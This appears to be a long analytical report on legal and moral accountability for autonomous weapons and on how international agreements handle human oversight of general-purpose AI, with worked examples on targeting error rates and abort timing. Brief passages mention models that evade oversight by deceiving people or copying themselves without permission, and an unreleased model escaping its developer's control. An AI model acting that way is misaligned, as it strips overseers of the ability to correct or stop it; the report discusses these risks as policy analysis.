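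Sparrow thought this reply unfair to the commander once a weapon really chooses its own targets. It does seem fair to blame people for the risks they take, but that establishes only recklessness or negligence, which is less than responsibility for a massacre. The difference matters in court because ICC judges have read the Rome Statute's general rule on intent as excluding recklessness. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. The reply therefore closes most of the gap in moral responsibility but leaves part of the gap in criminal responsibility. States could narrow the criminal gap by making reckless deployment a crime, much as they punish reckless driving.

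If the commander took only a small and reasonable risk, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true of many accidents, and it is not obviously a flaw in morality. Sparrow would reply that someone must be accountable for killing in war.

Sparrow's second premise leaves out states, but a government can admit a breach, pay compensation and change its procedures even if no individual was at fault. However, states do not necessarily answer for everything a machine does. The rules on attacks mostly require care rather than success, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches them. Victims also have few places to bring a claim, since the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually grant foreign states immunity. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing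 290 people, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

Others reply that the accountability gap is no wider for autonomous weapons than for other complex weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges because it judged the errors unintentional. People made all the important decisions in Kunduz, so autonomy can't be the main reason why mistaken strikes go unprosecuted.

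Autonomy may still make such strikes harder to explain. Investigators could ask the gunship's crew why they chose that building. An autonomous drone has no crew to ask, it is destroyed when it explodes, and if the enemy jammed its radio, it may have sent back no pictures. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that on such missions nobody can verify what the drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. Autonomous weapons probably add more to the difficulty of finding out what happened than to the difficulty of punishing those responsible.

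### When the operator takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

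In another case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers.

An officer with two minutes to check each recommended target is in a similar position. If the officer misses an error, they can be blamed because they signed the file and a rule required careful review. Whoever set the quota may have followed every rule. A fair inquiry would examine what each person could have known and changed, starting with those who had the most power to change things.

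### What "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" means

This formula goes back to the GGE's 2019 principles. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, a later chair's summary put the legal idea behind it more plainly: IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines. The formula's main use is to rule out the excuse that the machine was responsible. A commander cannot answer an accusation by saying that the software chose the target, and a government cannot treat the weapon as a soldier who disobeyed orders.

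But the formula does not specify which person is responsible. Matthias and Sparrow could accept it without changing their arguments, since they also think that a machine cannot bear the blame. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the formula and added that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. That is largely right for individuals but too strong for states, which can owe reparation for a weapon that nobody controlled.

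### The responsibility paragraphs of the Geneva text

Box V of the December 2025 rolling text has five paragraphs on responsibility. The table compares them with existing law.

| What the GGE on LAWS draft asked for | Does it add to existing law? |
|---|---|
| States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain accountable for their decisions | No |
| States "must" ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command | Hardly. States already have to prosecute war crimes and keep their forces under responsible command |
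| States "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training | Partly. Training in the law of war is an old duty, but the attention to interfaces and to autonomous functions is new |
| States "must" prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction | No, apart from naming LAWS |
| States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents and act on them | A little. The duty covers incidents that only "may involve" violations |

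Much of this fairly clearly survived. On 3 September 2026, the day before the adoption, Peru's delegate praised the draft for recognising that accountability cannot pass to machines and for requiring a responsible chain of human control and command, according to the United Nations transcript. When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he or she listed measures on responsibility and accountability among its contents, according to the UN transcript. Türkiye's list of paragraphs that use "must" includes 41 and 42, which by their position probably belong to this part. The final wording on interfaces, training and investigations is less certain, so the December text is only a guide to it.

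The chain of command matters because it lets an investigator identify who approved the mission, who set its limits and who launched the weapon. Stop Killer Robots objected to the phrase "chain of human command", arguing that such chains must always be human anyway. The duty to ensure individual accountability also carries the risk that Elish described, because a government that needs to show it has held someone accountable will find the operator at the bottom of the chain most convenient to blame.

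Better interfaces and training offer some protection against that. A screen that shows only "military vehicle, 91%" gives the operator little basis for judging whether the software is right. A clearer one would also show the image, its age and how often the software is wrong about vehicles of that kind. If an army provides neither this information nor the training to use it, the operator has a good defence, and the people who chose the interface have to account for their choice. But the December text said only that states "should" provide these things.

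The paragraph on investigations has two weaknesses. It requires "internal" mechanisms, so an army can investigate itself and keep the findings secret. It also does not require anyone to keep the records an investigation would need. The July draft's traceability requirement would have helped. The ICRC had asked states to retain it, and Peru was still praising it on 3 September, but the group cut it before adopting the report.

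### A bus on a busy road

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition along a road for an hour to look for military lorries and troop buses. In tests, the software recognised 90% of military vehicles and wrongly classed 2% of large civilian vehicles as military. Nothing malfunctions on this mission, but the munition dives into a bus and kills eleven villagers on their way to market. As in the ICRC's example, the bus had carried soldiers that morning.

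An error rate of 2% sounds low, but the danger depends on the traffic. The chance that a vehicle the software classes as military is actually civilian is

*C* × *f* / (*C* × *f* + *M* × *d*)

where *C* is the number of large civilian vehicles on the road, *f* the share of them that the software wrongly classes as military, *M* the number of military vehicles and *d* the share of those that it recognises. With 200 civilian and 5 military vehicles, the software would produce 4 false matches and 4.5 correct ones on average, so the chance is 47%. With only 20 civilian vehicles it falls to 8%.

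According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the duty to verify applies to the particular object and not to its category, so it is not enough for a commander to argue that troop buses are lawful targets. Knowing that rocket launchers are military does not establish that the thing a sensor has detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". An attack in which nearly half the matches are civilian is very hard to reconcile with that duty.

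**Moral responsibility.** The commander deserves blame if they knew the error rate and the traffic, or could easily have learned them. If the test report never reached the commander, whoever withheld it deserves much of the blame instead. The officials who accepted a 2% error rate without asking where the army would use the munition also deserve some blame.

**Criminal liability.** The commander meant to destroy a military vehicle. At the ICC, an honest mistake of fact can defeat a charge of intentionally directing an attack against civilians, because the crime requires intent. A national or military court might convict for negligence or dereliction of duty, depending on its law. The prosecution's case would be strongest if someone had shown the commander the 47% figure before launch.

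**Command responsibility.** A munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so if the officer who launched it committed none either, superiors cannot be liable under command responsibility. A general who told every brigade to use these munitions on busy roads could be liable only for giving that order.

**State responsibility.** The launch was the state's own conduct. The victims would have to persuade their government to bring a claim, or find a court that would hear them, and then show that the army neglected feasible precautions such as counting the traffic. The claim is strong at 47% and weaker at 8%. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* lists misidentified targets and undetected civilians among the causes of civilian deaths, and notes that the risk was sometimes nearly impossible to identify beforehand. If this was such a case, the state may not have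 broken the law, though it could still choose to pay the families.

**Developer liability.** The company delivered what the army ordered, so it is hard to call the product defective. That would change if the company had hidden test results or left buses out of the tests. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, American military suppliers have a further defence against design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

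Investigators would need these records to tell who is responsible:

- the software version, its settings and its test results for civilian buses;
- the mission order, any legal advice and the traffic information available before launch;
- what the crew's screen showed, and when;
- the munition's last images and the classification it gave the bus.

The army holds almost all of this. The last item burns with the munition unless the munition has already transmitted the data. Without it, investigators can prove that the munition hit a bus but not how the software classified the bus. They can't distinguish a known 2% error from a fault in the software, so they can't tell whether to investigate the commander or the company.

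In a real case with some of the same features, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three Ukrainian civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that people had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysis found no link to an operator, but it did find a commercially available Nvidia chip that the drone used to steer itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. Perhaps nobody did, which would be a serious obstacle for a prosecutor. But people chose before launch to attack fuel tanks at a petrol station. Without knowing what the drone detected, Russia could answer whether those tanks were a lawful target and whether an explosion there would endanger too many civilians.

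### When the software comes from a general-purpose model

Suppose the bus classifier runs on a general-purpose model that one company trained and a second company adapted for the army. After the army tests the classifier, the first company releases an update that improves the model on average but raises the error rate for civilian buses and lorries from 2% to 6%. The second company installs the update, and nobody repeats the tests. On the busy road, the chance that a match is civilian rises from 47% to 73%.

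The first company is hard to blame for this strike if it didn't know that anyone was using its model to classify buses. If it sold the model for targeting and its engineers helped install it, ignorance is a much weaker excuse. The second company knew about this use but changed the product without testing it. The army treated an update to a weapon like an update to office software. All three could have prevented the error, and each can blame the other two.

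The records are now in three places. The first company has the training data and version history, the second has the changes it made, and the army has the mission logs. The model's explanation of why it chose the bus doesn't replace these records, because it is newly generated text and may not describe the process that produced the classification. Türkiye's reservation about source code, recorded in the UN transcript, suggests that governments may also resist disclosure.

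Under the broad reading of the Geneva definition that Aurel Sari gives in EJIL: Talk!, the model might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. That would give the army a reason to examine the model and its updates, but the state would still have to conduct the review. If the same software only recommended the bus as a target and an officer approved the strike, the combination would not be a LAWS, so the responsibility paragraphs would not apply and the officer would be the easiest person to blame.

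Claimants suing the companies in an American court would face two barriers. They might overcome the first, the 1988 defence, because it suits a missile built to government plans better than a model that a company designed for general use. The second is wartime immunity. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of the Iranian airliner's passengers against the United States and the companies that had helped build the cruiser's Aegis air-defence system. The court held that the law did not allow such claims over combat operations, whatever the quality of the equipment.

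### What states and the ICRC have said about developers

Belgium was unusually direct at the GGE in March 2026. Its delegate said that when autonomous weapons go astray, "developers and manufacturers will be held accountable" for failing to exercise the due diligence expected of the private sector, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also said that scientists and industry, including the AI industry and others in the supply chain, want guidance from states to reduce their legal risks. Due diligence is a standard of care, so a company that tested its product properly and warned its customer might satisfy it even if people died. Belgium did not say which courts would apply the standard, and the American cases suggest that some would refuse to.

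The ICRC's 2026 working paper proposed a ban on weapons that target people. The ban would cover developing these weapons as well as using them, but states would have to impose it on companies through national law.

The adopted report does less than either wanted. Human Rights Watch says it removed the references to design and development. The December draft had said that responsibility should be considered across a weapon's "entire life cycle", which would at least have drawn attention to the people who build it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the adopted text for assigning no responsibility to technology companies and wants a treaty that makes them liable. The December duty to suppress violations by "persons" under a state's jurisdiction could cover a company's staff, if that wording survived. But selling a model that later misclassifies a bus is not in itself a violation of international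 law, so a government could meet that duty without acting against the company.

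## Human oversight of general-purpose AI in international agreements

In the bus example, the army, the company that adapted the software and the company that trained the model each held part of the records, and none could see the full set. Records are normally split this way with general-purpose models. A commander can limit a weapon's targets, area and flight time before launch, but a general-purpose model has no mission until somebody gives it one, and millions of users may give it different ones at the same moment. An agreement on overseeing such a model therefore has to specify who oversees what, and when.

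### Three levels of oversight

- **One use.** A doctor checks the model's reading of a scan before treating the patient.
- **The product on the market.** The company that sells the software tests it, watches for failures, and corrects or withdraws it. A regulator may check that the company does so.
- **Training and internal use.** The developer monitors the model while training it and while its own staff use it, before any customer has access.

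Good oversight at one level doesn't make up for its absence at another. A doctor can catch a misread scan, but is unlikely to notice that an update has made the software slightly worse at reading children's scans. A regulator with thousands of reports might notice, but cannot tell that a particular doctor is too tired to check anything. Unlike a missile in a factory, a model can be in use inside its developer's network, where it may be writing code for its successor. Neither the doctor nor the regulator can see that use.

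Four texts contain the main international wording on civilian AI. The oldest is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. The EU's AI Act (2024) is a regional law, but it also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

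| | One use | Product on the market | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| UNESCO | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Council of Europe | Yes | Yes, but each party chooses how to deal with companies | Mostly not, until the system is available for use |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Partly, for the most capable models |

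### What counts as oversight

The OECD asks "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, to put safeguards in place, and gives "capacity for human agency and oversight" only as an example. The 2024 revision of its recommendation added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's life cycle runs from design to retirement and includes building the model, but the recommendation doesn't specify who should watch a model in training or what they should look for.

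Oversight in UNESCO's recommendation is broader and covers "inclusive public oversight" as well as checks by individuals, so a parliamentary committee might count. People may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the decision to do so must remain theirs, and "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". An earlier paragraph calls for "final human determination" where a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

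This is the clearest sentence on the subject in any of the four texts, but it leaves a lot open. Some exceptions are sensible. If an implanted defibrillator used AI to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm, nobody would want it to wait for a doctor's approval. The word "ceded" is harder to interpret. An officer who signs 300 recommended targets in a shift has formally kept the decision, but UNESCO gives no test for whether the officer has kept it in practice.

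The Council of Europe (2024) treaty obliges parties to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks, but that article does not use the word "human". The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) counts regulators, audits, codes of practice and education programmes as oversight, and only encourages parties to include human oversight among their mechanisms. A country could probably comply by having a good inspectorate, even if nobody checked individual decisions. That might protect people better than a hurried official who approves everything, but most people would take "human oversight" to mean something else.

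The EU is much more specific. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Its provider has to make it possible for them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
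- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together these rules cover most of what a reviewer needs, except time. They set no maximum number of cases per shift, although a court might well decide that someone with ten seconds per case cannot oversee the system "effectively".

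When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings may lead to arrest or deportation, so the waiver removes the second check for some of the people who need it most.

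For general-purpose models, the Act instead has the developer and the Commission oversee the model as a whole, and does not require anyone to review individual outputs. Developers must document the model and inform companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

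### Accountability and remedies

The OECD wants AI actors to be accountable according to their roles, and to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that others can analyse an output later. UNESCO asks states to ensure that they can always attribute responsibility to a physical person or an existing legal entity. This rules out holding the machine responsible, much as the Geneva principles on weapons do.

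The Council of Europe treaty would be more useful in practice to someone harmed by a system. Its parties must ensure that authorised bodies receive documentation about systems that may significantly affect human rights. Affected people must get enough information to contest decisions made or substantially informed by a system, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. The explanatory report describes accountability as the ability to trace decisions to particular people or entities. The treaty also calls for tests, "where appropriate", before first use and after significant modifications. Delegates in Geneva removed the corresponding rules on traceability and modified weapons from their text in September 2026, so the civilian agreements are now stricter on both points.

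The treaty limits its own obligations. Parties must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required" by their other international obligations and in a way consistent with their domestic legal systems. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, called the wording of the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised serious questions about enforcing them. Her criticism seems too harsh for the duty to provide information, which is fairly concrete, but justified for the article on oversight.

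The EU leaves most compensation claims to other laws. A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software will then be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

### Who has joined and what is in force

Forty-seven jurisdictions, including the EU, have endorsed the OECD principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet. The G20, whose members include China, India and Russia, drew its own AI principles from the 2019 version. The OECD added the clause on overriding and decommissioning systems five years later, so those three governments have not accepted it by endorsing the G20 text.

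All 193 member states adopted the UNESCO recommendation by acclamation in November 2021, according to UNESCO. The United States was not among them, and UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) lists it as a non-member observer at the drafting talks. It rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026. The recommendation has the widest support of the four texts but is not legally binding. Governments might have been more careful about "life and death decisions" if it had been binding.

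The Council of Europe's AI treaty would be legally binding, but it is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five, because the EU is not a member state. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed from outside Europe. China, India, Russia and the African states have not signed, although the preamble refers to a "globally applicable" framework.

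Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A developer could therefore face strict rules in one country and a voluntary code in another that has accepted the same treaty.

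The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 14 and the other high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them days before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

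The delay will last longer for some systems. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same model are also exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to start selling before that date and to put off significant design changes. The amendment also relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

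So in December 2026 the most detailed rule on human oversight in any of these texts does not yet bind anyone.

### Training and internal use

Public law is weakest when only the developer has access to the model. The Council of Europe treaty excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, if a system later becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. That helps after release but would not help anyone notice a problem during training.

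It is also unclear what "available for use" means. Suppose a developer keeps a model from the public but lets 2,000 employees use it to write software and run experiments. This could count as use or as research. Governments did not settle the question, and they may not have considered such a case.

The AI Act goes further, though it has a similar gap. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The developer must also assess risks that stem from the model's development. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble adds that the duties do not apply to a developer's own model used in purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased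 model that only helps to design the next one might qualify. If it escaped the company's control, it might well affect outsiders' rights, but the developer would not have had to meet these duties before the escape.

A voluntary EU code of practice partly fills the gap. Most large American developers have signed its safety chapter. The chapter lists loss of control among the risks to assess and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 amendment describes such codes as having limited legal effect.

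### What governments signed at the summits

Governments discussed this level more openly at the AI summits, at least at first. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, including China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The signatories listed "appropriate human oversight" among the issues to address, alongside accountability, privacy and bias, and warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also gave developers of the most capable models a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

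The strongest wording came from a ministerial meeting in Seoul in May 2024, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, for instance if it deceived people or copied itself without permission. Most earlier international texts dealt with whether a person was overseeing the system, not whether the system could evade that oversight. A stop button under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is little help if the model has copied itself elsewhere. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies separately pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

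The Paris summit in February 2025 shifted the emphasis to public benefit, access and sustainability, as France and its co-chair India had wanted. The closing statement called for "human-centric" and trustworthy AI but did not take up the Seoul language on models that evade oversight. China signed the statement, while Britain and the United States refused for nearly opposite reasons. The British government thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

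In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 governments endorsed a declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. Its measures are voluntary and largely concern access to AI, skills and economic growth. The declaration probably attracted more governments than Bletchley partly because it required less of them. Although the United States signed, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that his country still rejected global governance of AI.

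Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America saw the new emphasis as a correction. A ministry in Nairobi that rents access to an American or Chinese model can train its staff to check the output, but it has almost no influence over the model's training and may lack the experts and computers to test it. Countries therefore need access and skills for oversight as well as for growth, but these do not replace oversight. A country with its own data centre still cannot inspect a foreign developer's unreleased model.

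### Statements at the United Nations

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for monitoring throughout the life cycle of AI so that people can press a pause button at critical moments. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, stressed human rights and said no state should use AI to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI and preferred that experts discuss it elsewhere. Brazil also warned against treating a mostly civilian technology as a security matter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that governments should not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone and needed their own capacity to test it.

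China has repeated this language since. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI must always remain under human control and that people should be able to review, monitor and trace it. It also affirms each country's equal right to develop AI and opposes technological monopolies, a reference to American restrictions on chips. China hasn't explained at the UN how foreigners could verify that its developers control their models.

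The American position has changed more. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution, adopted without a vote, that promoted human oversight of automated decisions, for example through review or a human alternative. In the Security Council debate of September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list of experts for the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The United States objects to international institutions deciding what human oversight requires, rather than to human oversight itself.

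At the same debate in 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said that humanity's fate must not be left to an algorithm and that people must keep authority over life-and-death decisions. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, wanted a ban on military uses of AI without meaningful human control. The EU's main contribution is its own law, which it now also presents as its way of carrying out the Council of Europe treaty.

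When the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, it listed transparency, accountability and human oversight among the themes. That lets every member state discuss a subject on which smaller groups of countries have written most of the existing rules. But because the co-chairs only summarise the discussion, a government can praise human oversight there without accepting a definition of it.

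### The exclusions for defence and national security

The Dialogue leaves out military AI, as does the American resolution of 2024. The two binding texts have similar exclusions.

The Council of Europe treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence". Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". This is a little too strong, since the treaty still covers ordinary police work and human rights treaties continue to apply. The clause's bigger weakness is that each government decides what its security interests are.

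The AI Act excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor.

Institutional limits help explain these clauses. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps national defence out of its work, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Supporters can also point out that the law of war already governs the battlefield, but that law has no counterpart to Article 14. It doesn't list what a reviewer must be able to understand, and it contains no explicit duty to guard against automation bias.

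Both exclusions depend on how a system is used rather than on its technology. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers "dual use" systems when they serve purposes other than national security. The AI Act likewise applies to an army's software when the army lends it to the police for work on ordinary crime.

The OECD and UNESCO texts have no clause exempting defence. A defence ministry could still argue that UNESCO limited its recommendation to matters within its mandate, which does not obviously include targeting.

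### The same model in a hospital and a targeting cell

Suppose a developer sells a large general-purpose model in the EU. One company uses it to build software that reads chest scans and recommends patients for urgent surgery. Another uses it to build software that reads drone images and recommends buildings to attack. A surgeon in an EU country approves the surgery recommendations, and an officer in the same country's army approves the attack recommendations.

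| Source of the duty | Hospital | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer must document and test the model | The same duties cover the model, but not its use for targeting |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The software must allow effective oversight, from August 2028 | Excluded |
| AI Act, duties of users | The hospital must assign competent staff with authority, from August 2028 | Excluded |
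| Council of Europe treaty, once in force | Oversight, information and a way to complain | Excluded |
| OECD and UNESCO | Oversight and accountability, not binding | Arguably the same, not binding |
| Law of war | Does not govern the treatment decision | Feasible precautions, including verification of the target |
| 2026 Geneva elements on autonomous weapons | Not relevant | Do not apply, because a person approves the attack |

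The protections in the hospital column are weaker than they look. If the first copy of the scan software goes on sale in July 2028, Article 14 will not apply to that version until its design changes significantly. Until then, the hospital depends on medical device law and the surgeon's considerable professional duties. The European Commission can also limit the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. A patient can ask for the records, complain to a regulator or sue.

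The officer has a binding duty to verify each target but no comparable right to software that makes this possible. A sensible army would write Article 14 into its contract. The contract could require the supplier to show the age of each image and the error rate for each type of building, and to provide a way to halt the system. No international text obliges the army to include such terms, and outsiders would rarely see the contract.

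Suppose the developer releases an update that makes the model worse at reading grainy images, and several hospitals report missed tumours. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer has to track and report serious incidents, and it may find the fault through the hospitals' complaints. The targeting software makes similar mistakes, but the army classifies its mission records. It is doubtful whether a wrongful strike involving an excluded system would count as a serious incident under the Act, and the developer might never hear of one. The army could also learn of the flaw from the hospitals' reports, if somebody there knows which model its software runs on.

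## The ability to intervene, from aborting an attack to halting a model

An army that never hears of a fault in its targeting software gains little from being able to switch it off. Whether anyone can really intervene depends on four questions:

- **Who can act?** Someone needs the authority to stop the system and access to its controls.
- **On what signal?** Something has to tell them that the system is going wrong.
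- **By what means?** They need a command, switch, timer or legal order that works on this system.
- **In how much time?** All of this has to take effect before the harm does.

A bad answer to any of the four questions can make good answers to the other three useless. For example, a crew with an abort button and two minutes to use it will still let a munition hit a bus if their screen labels the bus a troop carrier.

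### Stopping a weapon

An abort command is a radio message that makes a weapon break off its attack. The operator of the American Switchblade, a small loitering munition that soldiers fire from a tube, can call off its attack during the final dive. Israel's Harop, another loitering munition, sends video to its operator, who can return it to circling. Designers must also decide whether a weapon flies home, crashes in an empty field or explodes in the air after its attack is aborted.

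Self-deactivation needs no operator, because the weapon disarms or destroys itself when a timer or battery runs out. States have required this of some weapons for more than a century. Under the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines, unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the CCW's mine protocol, as amended in 1996, allows no more than 10% to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The deactivation measure in the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons had no comparable figure, so an army could claim compliance more easily but would have more trouble proving it.

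A geographical limit confines attacks to a chosen area. The crew that launches a British Brimstone missile can program it to ignore targets outside such an area and to destroy itself if it finds none inside. The limit depends on the weapon's navigation, though, and an enemy that sends false satellite signals can make a drone miscalculate its position. A timer is a useful backup because it needs no signal. If its navigation fails, a munition that flies at 120 km/h for 30 minutes could end up 60 km from the launch point. A commander who wants to be sure of not hitting a town 25 km away could cut the flight to 12 minutes, which limits it to 24 km.

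Time limits and geographic boundaries do not account for a tank that parks beside a clinic inside the permitted area, so a person or a system has to monitor the target to respond.

### When a person has time for a veto

The time left for a veto is

*t* = *d* / *v* − *n* − *c*

where *d* is the distance still to cover when the software picks a target, *v* the speed, *n* the time a person needs to notice and *c* the time they need to decide and send the command. If *t* is negative, the veto exists only on paper.

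The table uses invented but plausible figures and allows 10 seconds to notice and 20 to decide. For the ship's gun, *d* is how far the incoming missile travels between appearing on radar and the last moment the gun can usefully open fire.

| Case | Distance | Speed | Travel time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loitering munition picks a distant lorry | 3 km | 50 m/s | 60 s | 30 s |
| The same munition picks a nearby lorry | 1 km | 50 m/s | 20 s | −10 s |
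| A ship's gun faces a slower missile | 22 km | 300 m/s | 73 s | 43 s |
| A ship's gun faces a faster missile | 22 km | 900 m/s | 24 s | −6 s |

An operator can sometimes stop a munition in one attack but not the same munition in the next, so any general claim that "the operator can always abort" should specify a minimum distance. An army could try to make the second attack stoppable by giving the operator less time to decide. The shorter time limit in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment was seven seconds, which would leave three seconds to spare here. But people in that experiment sometimes accepted wrong advice, so a hurried veto may not be much of a safeguard.

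Designers can also add time to intervene. If the munition has to circle for 30 seconds after choosing a target, the second case changes from being 10 seconds short to having 20 seconds to spare. However, a lorry doing 60 km/h moves 500 metres in that time, and the enemy has longer to shoot the munition down. These drawbacks are often acceptable when the targets are lorries.

A ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile while they decide whether to fire. If one slower missile is approaching, they have time to approve the shot. If four of these arrive together and each decision takes 20 seconds, the crew needs 90 seconds but has 73. Against the faster missile, they don't have time to approve even one shot. Their main decision comes earlier, when they choose whether to set the gun to automatic, and the best time to protect an airliner is before they switch it over.

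### Jamming, swarms and forged commands

An abort command can't reach a weapon if the enemy jams its radio link, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it aborts, an enemy can defeat it by jamming alone, and if it carries on, the operator can no longer call off the attack.

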